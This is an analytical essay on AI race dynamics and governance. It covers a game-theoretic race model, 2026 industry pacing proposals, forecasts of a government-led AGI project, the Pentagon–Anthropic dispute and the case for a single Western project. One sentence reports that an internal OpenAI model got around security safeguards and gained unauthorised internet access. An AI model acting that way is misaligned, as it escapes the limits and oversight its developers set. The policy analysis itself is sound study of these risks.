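Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, that the lead has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it in early 2024, and that the median stay at the top is about seven weeks.

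So the leading developers are close together, though perhaps not quite as close as seven weeks suggests. The stays are counted by model, so one also ends when a company replaces its own best model. Companies that release smaller improvements more often will also swap places more often, even if the gap between them stays the same. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for particular tests, which makes some models look better than they are.

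The index also leaves out unreleased models. METR estimates that the best internal models are about two months ahead of the best public ones, which is roughly as long as a company typically stays at the top. A company that has just lost the public lead may therefore still be ahead with an unreleased model, and its rivals cannot tell.

New developers keep entering the field. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025, and Safe Superintelligence raised a similar amount that year. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would cost about $1.4 billion. Either company could pay for one such run but would have little left for the experiments that have to come first. So not every well-funded laboratory could soon build general AI by present methods.

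### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how close competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

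A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

One unit of capability equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution, so a high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.

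Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the second by *D*. (This is a gap in capability, so it is different from a lead in months.) If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going just below *s* − *D*, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. Overtaking is not worth it as long as

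$$s - D \le s(1-e), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad s \le \frac{D}{e}.$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{e}\right).$$

If the leading project doubles its lead, it can be twice as careful, up to full safety. Greater enmity between projects forces the leader to be less careful, because its rival will accept more danger to win.

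If *e* = 1 and capabilities lie between 0 and 1, the leader's safety equals *D*, the gap between the top two teams. Because *n* random points divide a line into *n* + 1 stretches of equal average length, the average gap is 1/(*n* + 1). Expected safety is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. These figures match the paper's general formula for μ no greater than *e*, which gives a chance of disaster of 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

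Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = ½, μ = ½ | 50% | 78% | 67% |

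The third row shows most clearly why information can be dangerous. If neither team knows who is ahead, a small cut in safety makes a team only slightly more likely to win, and makes disaster more likely if it does. The cut isn't worth it, so both teams take full precautions. If both know that one team is barely ahead, the trailing team could win for certain with a small cut, so the leader has to cut its own precautions to prevent that.

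The model gives little reason to keep test scores secret in general, but some reason for caution when rivals are hostile and nearly level. The safest case in the table is one where teams do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought that was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be. Companies now know a great deal about their own models, so that case no longer applies. A rule making them publish what their internal models can do would move them from knowing only their own capability to knowing everyone's. In the table, that change makes no difference in two rows, raises the risk by about 8 percentage points in one and lowers it by 11 in another.

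### How far to trust the model

The model is useful for seeing which assumptions lead to a dangerous race, but its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *e* or μ.

The model already accounts for the harm a disaster would do to the companies that caused it, since every team gets 0 after a disaster. But setting *e* to 1 makes losing the race as bad as a disaster, and most executives would presumably rather see a rival succeed than die in an accident. If *e* is ¼, the chance of disaster with two teams and μ = 1 falls from 67 per cent to 23 per cent. On the other hand, each team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is, whereas a real company could cut its precautions without realising how much it was risking.

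The model also has only one prize, at the end of the race, and precautions never help a team win it. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that developers have an incentive to be safe in at least some respects, because their systems have to work in the real world. Companies also sell many AI systems before they reach general AI, and they can lose customers if one fails badly.

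Amodei (2026) thinks reputation can do more than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose position also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is encouraging a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices, and that even its best practices are inadequate.

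Reputation is also a weak safeguard when customers cannot see the danger. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Boeing's valuable reputation for safety did not prevent the plane's fatal crashes.

The other doubtful assumption is that the winner takes everything. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue against it in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. The scholars they answer expect one company to dominate because training a model is expensive while answering a question is cheap, and because more users bring more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. So far the evidence favours Goldstein and Salib, since a company that could lock in its advantage would not lose first place so often. The economist Brad DeLong draws a similar conclusion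 in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, using a chart by the investor Paul Kedrosky. He writes that if the top model's edge has really shrunk from 26 per cent to 6 per cent, AI is no longer a winner-takes-all market. The percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of Epoch's index is arbitrary, but the frequent changes of leader support his conclusion.

Automated research could make coming second much worse than it is today, if the first company to automate its research pulled away from rivals with fewer chips. Companies' expectations also affect the race. A company that believes being first to AGI will be decisive has a reason to cut its precautions, even if that belief is wrong.

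### Attempts at restraint in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes competition much as the race model does. It warns that automated research might improve AI faster than people can understand or control it, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but does not call for a pause.

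The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not all want the same thing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI was much more alarmed. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes him saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

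Amodei went further on 12 September, when he called for the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons, the growing role of AI in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
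3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

His rivals responded warmly. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and accepted embedded evaluators for OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own proposal for a standards body, which would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

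Governments were less receptive. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, and that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Amodei proposes cooperating with China while continuing to limit the chips it can buy. Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

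Antitrust law is another obstacle to a coordinated pause, though not to a company slowing down on its own. An agreement between competitors to delay their products can look like a cartel restricting supply, even if the motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its defence that low bids would endanger the public. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that companies worry that even working together on safety could attract scrutiny, and that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what the law permits.

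**A common limit.** In November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. He wanted to base the limits partly on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

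$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i.$$

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives OpenAI's own figures for a pretraining metric on which lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the models that began to solve long-standing mathematics problems consistently about 0.76. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

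Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that the measure is not comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total of 760 before dividing by the number of tokens, *N*. The model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.76, while the one that splits it into 1,200 scores 0.63 and appears to have crossed the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this. Agreeing on which text to use is harder, since OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which it is unlikely to give to competitors.

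Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. In the race model, this kind of openness can make things worse, but the model assumes that teams cannot make agreements. When they can, a common limit is still impossible if nobody knows how close the others are to it.

**Slowing down alone.** OpenAI and Anthropic have also delayed training without waiting for an agreement. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, saying no incident had prompted this. The same day,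 Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay proposing evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

Anthropic's delay is a real setback because it will last at least six weeks, and a typical model spends seven weeks at the top of Epoch's index. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

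Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. He supposes that AI, once it starts to improve itself, might need six more generations to reach the level he fears, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks.

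Amodei wants the law to require much longer waits. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his proposal for an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, with an exception for safety work. Over six generations, the initial waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra "year or two" that he said in September could greatly reduce the risk. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because a company could keep working with its older models while it waited.

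Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei opposes a full stop, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

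## A project led by a government

A government could build general AI in its own laboratory or take charge of a company that is close to building it. Officials already influence frontier developers through contracts, export rules and political pressure, so a clear test is needed to tell whether a government is leading a project or only influencing it.

*The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, the report of a 2025 forecasting workshop, offers such a test for the United States. A project is government-led only if the government does both of these things:

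1. It decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model.
2. It acquires the finished model, and so decides how to use it.

A project can count as government-led even if a company does all the work, as long as the government has official authority to start and stop the training. The company may also keep a copy of the AI, provided the government can use its own copy as it sees fit.

Much of what people call government control fails this test:

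| Arrangement | Does the government control training? | Does it acquire the model? | Government-led? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator must approve models before release | No | No | No |
| The president can halt training over safety fears, but the company keeps and sells the model | Yes | No | No |
| The law entitles the government to a copy of any militarily important model | No | Yes | No |
| An agency buys access to a commercial model | No | No, it uses the model on the seller's terms | No |
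| Intelligence agencies help a company protect its weights from spies | No | No | No |
| A company trains a model under a contract that gives officials both powers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If one law let the president halt training and another entitled the government to a copy of the model, a company's project could become government-led without a change of owner or any announcement of a national programme. Neither law would be enough alone. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for "golden shares", which let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk. The veto might cover training, but it would not give the government a copy of the model.

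The test covers only formal powers, so it misses cases where a president gets his way by threatening to cancel contracts. It also excludes cases where a government seizes a model just after training ends. Three of the workshop's participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system once it existed.

### The workshop's forecast

The participants made forecasts about a system called AIR-10, which would make leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster. In principle, one could test for this speedup by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which was which. AIR-10 does not have to be general AI, because a system could be excellent at AI research and poor at other work. It matters because some argue that automated research could turn a small lead into a large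 one.

The organisers asked participants to estimate the chance that the project would be government-led if AIR-10 were first built in the United States by the end of 2035. Because the estimate is conditional, a 34 per cent forecast would mean only a 17 per cent chance overall if the condition had an even chance of being met. The forecast also does not cover projects in other countries.

The organisers invited 26 people and 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, with experience in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory. They used the IDEA method ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). In a three-hour online session, each person made a forecast alone, saw the others' forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed the disagreements and then forecast again. The organisers averaged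 the final forecasts and did not ask for a consensus.

The average estimate was 34 per cent, with the forecasters averaging 28 per cent and the policy experts 40 per cent. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90 per cent confident would contain an ideally informed forecaster's answer. On average, these ranges ran from 11 to 61 per cent.

The participants divided the 34 per cent among five forms of project:

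| Form | Chance | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium: the government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% | It would not have to pick a winner | Rival companies may not work well together |
| Contractor: one company agrees to build the system | 9% | The company gets money and some legal protection | Congress may be slow to fund it |
| Government laboratory: officials run the whole project | 4% | The state could ban private AGI research and hire the staff | Its laboratories are far behind in chips and talent |
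| Nationalisation: a company starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% | A sudden disaster could prompt it | Staff may resign in protest |
| Compulsion: the law forces a company to build the system | 3% | A military rival may have made a breakthrough | Companies already want to build it |

The consortium comes first partly because any project with two laboratories counts as one. A government could hire one contractor while that company's rivals carried on, so the 34 per cent is not the chance of a centralised project.

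If a government-led project succeeded, participants on average gave a 46 per cent chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control it. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a 16 per cent chance of military or intelligence control and 18 per cent of civilian control. Several participants reasoned that national security would be the main motive, so a security agency would probably run the project. In favour of civilian control, the Department of Energy has more supercomputers, and a military project might exclude the many foreign researchers at leading companies.

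### What history suggests

The organisers also collected 35 past American innovations and sorted them into five reference classes, groups of cases that resemble advanced AI in some way. The government led 78 per cent of the megaprojects, each costing more than 0.1 per cent of GDP. It led 63 per cent of ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57 per cent of technologies with beneficial and harmful uses, 40 per cent of technologies that spread through the whole economy, and 23 per cent of past AI developments. A statistical tool that weighted the classes equally gave a 59 per cent chance that the government would lead AIR-10, with a range of 21 to 88 per cent.

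Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts after seeing this history, but the group's final forecast was still far below 59 per cent. The lower figure seems reasonable because past AI is the closest comparison, and private projects produced more than three-quarters of it. One participant also pointed out that the government has led fewer technology projects since the Cold War.

The forecast deserves only modest weight. It came from just eleven people, and their views barely converged during discussion. Differences in their first answers accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in their last ones. Only two studies support the accuracy of this kind of method over years or decades. AIR-10 may also be the wrong milestone, because officials might not take notice until a more impressive system appears. One participant expected laboratories to pass the threshold "without any government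 attention". In 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a government project at only 13 per cent, though its question was about "transformative AI" and had different conditions.

### How large a national project could be

A national project could combine the chips and electricity now split among competing companies. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI what the United States could achieve by the end of 2027.

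The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA's budget at the peak of the Apollo programme was 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. In one scenario, the government spends the larger amount every year for three years, with 80 per cent of it going on hardware.

At 2025 prices, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and they assume this improves by 30 per cent a year. The three years of purchases then provide

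$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times (2.44 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{22}$$

operations a second, or about 17 million H100e. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, doubled by the use of less precise numbers, these chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

As a check, Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's American sales and assumed that one project took most of the chips. That gives 27 million H100e, which they say could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Under the first estimate's speed assumptions, the total would be about 1.9 × 10²⁹, close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹. A training run of that size would be about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

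Electricity is the next constraint. At the power draw of an H100 server in 2025, 27 million H100e would need about 38 gigawatts (GW), including overheads such as cooling. Berg and Ho estimate only 7.4 GW, somewhat more than New York City's average use, because they assume that chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year and run at 40 per cent utilisation. The second assumption may be too optimistic, since a chip working at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed can still draw most of its full power. Without that assumption, the project might need up to 18 GW. Berg and Ho expected the power to come from 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, with the government using emergency powers to give the project priority. That capacity would cover their 7.4 GW but only about half of the 18 GW.

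Berg and Ho acknowledge several other problems. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project and also cut off its supply of chips. Huge orders would raise prices. Developers also need time for trial runs before a very large training run, and money does not remove that delay. The estimate assumes strong political support throughout, and they do not predict that a project will happen. Since nobody started one in 2025, the 2027 date is no longer realistic, though the method still works for a later start.

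Companies can now spend on a similar scale. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. That averages about $52 billion a year from one company, roughly a fifth of the Apollo figure. So a state's main advantage may be its power to combine what companies already have. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, about the same increase as a year of normal growth.

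### Whether a government project is inevitable

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a national project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He argued that spending on AI would grow enormously and produce AGI, that AGI would be essential to military competition, and that the national security establishment would therefore take over. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China made a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme its top recommendation.

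One can accept his premises and still reject the conclusion. Electricity and steel also became essential to military power, but the United States did not put either industry inside a secret government project. It bought what they produced and kept its weapon designs secret. The state runs an unusually large share of the supply chain for nuclear weapons.

The disagreement is partly about how much a general AI model would need added to it before it was useful in war. If it needs secret data, special tools and military expertise, the Pentagon can guard those and buy the model from a company. If it can do almost anything as soon as someone switches it on, anyone who steals the weights gets the military capability too. AGI sounds more like the second case. But that is only a reason to guard the weights very closely, which a government could require without deciding when training starts or stops.

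Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* also points out that the US government began and oversaw the atomic bomb project, whereas private companies began and funded AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also thinks nuclear analogies are misleading AI policy. The US government would have to take over an existing industry or catch up with it, and by the time it was alarmed enough to try, a company might already have built general AI.

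Aschenbrenner's prediction could still come true, especially since many arrangements would count as "some form" of project. His argument gives good reason to think heavy government involvement is likely, but it does not show that government leadership is inevitable.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The closest the United States came to a fight over control in 2026 was a dispute about how the military could use a model it had bought. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complaining that the company wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". OpenAI signed a contract that allowed "all lawful purposes".

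On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The government relied on two laws, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California rejected one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic could influence the model through training and updates. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges considered the company's motives irrelevant because the legal question depended on its conduct.

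Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would discourage developers from building in safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

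The dispute shows why officials who want full control of a model might commission their own, since a model they buy may refuse some tasks. But the Pentagon responded by excluding Anthropic, and did not force it to train a different model or hand over the weights.

### Washington's programmes in late 2026

The Genesis Mission sounds most like a national AI project. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an order calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as quoted in Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*. The order directs the Department of Energy to work with national laboratories, universities and companies on a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, mainly to speed up scientific research. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that leading developers have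 committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to it, about 1 per cent of one year's spending in the Apollo-sized project that Berg and Ho imagine. The department might lead the training of scientific models this way, but that would not put it in charge of building general AI.

The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement between the government and six AI and chip companies, which still run their own projects. The companies signed it on 29 September, and it includes the embedded evaluators that Amodei had called for. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The accord gives the government no authority over training and no right to a model. Common Dreams objects that no American authority can halt dangerous frontier development in advance. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June covered only models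 that the company had already trained.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name is misleading. Trump's announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), assigns the force to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not be a research laboratory.

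The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force commissioned a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability". The charter also proposes examining whether companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton may instead let the industry set up its own standards body (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

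### Whether 2026 should change the forecast

None of these programmes passes the workshop's test, but several of the participants' reasons look different now. Some had expected officials to overlook AIR-10. That is less likely when the head of national intelligence runs a task force on AI. Participants also regarded nationalisation as politically out of the question. It is still unlikely, but people now argue about it openly. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state control. (Whether a single national project would be safer is the subject of the next section.)

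Other developments make a government-led project less likely. Four participants thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government could organise one, and a year later the US government is still deciding what its role should be. The administration has so far chosen voluntary commitments and resisted tighter regulation. Democrats won majorities in Congress in November, which may make it harder for Trump to get money for a huge project, although a consortium might need little public funding.

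On balance, there is no strong reason to move far from the 34 per cent estimate, though it should probably be lower if AIR-10 arrives in the next year or two. The chance that the government takes control of a *finished* system has probably risen, but the workshop did not estimate this. Clayton's appointment slightly favours intelligence or military control over civilian control, although the Genesis Mission belongs to the Department of Energy.

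### What Beijing might do with a breakthrough

Beijing has so far let Chinese companies publish many of their best models. It may be less relaxed about one that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities as well as Anthropic's Mythos can. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagined a Chinese company, Z.ai, developing such a model, and described three ways the government might respond:

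- **Let it rip.** Z.ai publishes the weights as usual. Criminals can use them, and Beijing introduces stricter licensing for later models.
- **Restricted release.** Ministries and important state companies get the model first and use it to fix their own systems. Other Chinese companies get access months later, and the public gets a weakened version.
- **Black box.** The security services keep the full model for the state, and Z.ai becomes a national champion that builds further models for the government.

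Four of ChinaTalk's contributors gave probabilities:

| | Jordan | Aqib | Lily | Irene | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let it rip | 20% | 45% | 35% | 30% | 32.5% |
| Restricted release | 65% | 45% | 45% | 25% | 45% |
| Black box | 15% | 10% | 20% | 45% | 22.5% |

These are informal guesses by colleagues, and the averages hide a real disagreement. Aqib gave weight to the release of Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model that seemed to face little official scrutiny. Jordan thought that the benefits of openness were spread thinly, while the harms would fall on a security state with no wish to share its hacking tools. He also doubted that Beijing would nationalise a company, because Xi Jinping had learned from an earlier crackdown on technology firms that the state could not produce such breakthroughs itself. Irene pointed to China's history of secret strategic programmes, including its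 nuclear weapons. (A later section covers whether a state could hide such a project.)

Beijing shows some signs of moving towards tighter control. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report from 7 July that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Later that month, Xi praised openness in a speech but also called for risk warnings, emergency responses and permanent human control of AI. Neither is a decision, and limits on foreign access would still leave companies in charge of what they train.

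By the workshop's test, none of the three scenarios begins with a government-led project, because in all of them Z.ai decides to train the model. Under restricted release, the state controls who uses the model. In the black box scenario, the state also acquires it, but only after training. The next model could count as government-led if officials decide when Z.ai starts and stops training it and then take it for the government's own use.

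## Whether one project is safer than several

A government that took charge of AI development could leave several projects running. It could also centralise them, by merging the frontier developers or shutting down all but the leader. The case for centralising has three premises:

1. A single project has no domestic rivals, so it can afford to spend time on safety.
2. A single project can protect its model weights better than several can.
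3. If the work becomes too dangerous, one authority can stop it.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine this case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. "Western" here mostly means American. Davidson and Hadshar think it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but they tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. The note drew detailed criticism from readers.

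### Racing at home and abroad

In the race model described earlier, having fewer teams reduces the danger, which supports the first premise. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would reduce racing between American companies, but think the reduction might be small. Teams inside one project can race each other too. Rival companies also have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research, and a government can regulate a race without ending it.

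When a reader asked what regulation was meant, the reply listed thresholds for computing power, compulsory tests, transparency, security rules and perhaps licences for the riskiest work. In late 2026 the United States had little of this at federal level and relied mainly on a voluntary accord. Ending the domestic race therefore has a larger benefit than it would if companies were already under strict rules.

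Centralising might also give the United States a bigger lead over China, and so more time to pause before superintelligence. Berg and Ho estimated that merging the companies' chips would give the largest project about a year's worth of normal growth in computing power. If chips alone determined progress, the American lead could grow by up to a year.

That gain could easily disappear. China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently. A single American project would probably be more bureaucratic and might try fewer ideas. It might also find it politically hard to use its lead to pause, since a government that had centralised AI development to beat China would have to explain why it was slowing down. In their replies to readers, Hadshar and Davidson's side thought beating China was a much more likely motive for centralising than safety.

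Some readers thought that a single project would be slower, and that this was the best argument for it. One compared it to nuclear fusion, where he thought progress stalled after a faction favouring one type of reactor won most of the government funding. Another replied that fusion needed better magnets and materials, so centralisation was more likely a result of the difficulty than its cause. The Manhattan Project is a poor counterexample to the claim that a single project is slower, because hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before it began.

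If a single project is slower, it can't also be relied on to increase the lead over China. Supporters of centralising have to choose between these two benefits, or explain how the project would be fast at first and slow later.

### Keeping the weights safe

One project means fewer security systems that could fail, and it would probably have more money and government help for security. But security also depends on a project's size. If three companies with 100 employees each became a national project with 1,000, more people could leak secrets or spy. A single project would also be a more attractive target, and foreign states might start serious attacks earlier, before its defences were ready.

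One critic argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, because a thief needs just one copy of the weights. Hadshar and Davidson replied that what matters is whether every project is secure enough. They expected that the government could bring two to five projects up to level four, and maybe level five, of a widely used five-level security scale, though they say they are not security experts. The top levels are meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

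We should compare the security of a single project and separate companies when each reaches the same capability, rather than at the same date. If centralising speeds up development, the single project might build a dangerous model in 2028 that separate companies would have built in 2029. The companies would then have an extra year to improve their security, so a fast centralised project loses some of its advantage.

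On balance, the second premise is plausible but limited. Hadshar and Davidson think centralising is more likely to keep the weights from criminals and other less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to overcome better security and would have more reason to try.

### One authority that can stop

The third premise, that one project is easier to stop than many, is the strongest. Hadshar and Davidson's side agreed with this premise in the discussion. An order to a country's only project takes effect across the whole country, whereas a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a rival.

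But the premise supports a single authority over training, and a government can create one without merging the companies. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that companies could be required to get a central body's approval for any training run that would produce a significantly more capable model. A single merged project might still be easier to supervise, because officials would have fewer places to inspect and fewer executives to deal with.

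A single authority can also make the wrong decision for everyone. If its leaders wrongly conclude that a system is safe, no competing project will have tried a different approach.

This leads to a disagreement about how many attempts at AGI are desirable. One critic compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophes. Suppose each project has an independent 10 per cent chance of building a misaligned system, and one such system is enough to cause a disaster. With five projects, the chance of disaster is

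$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

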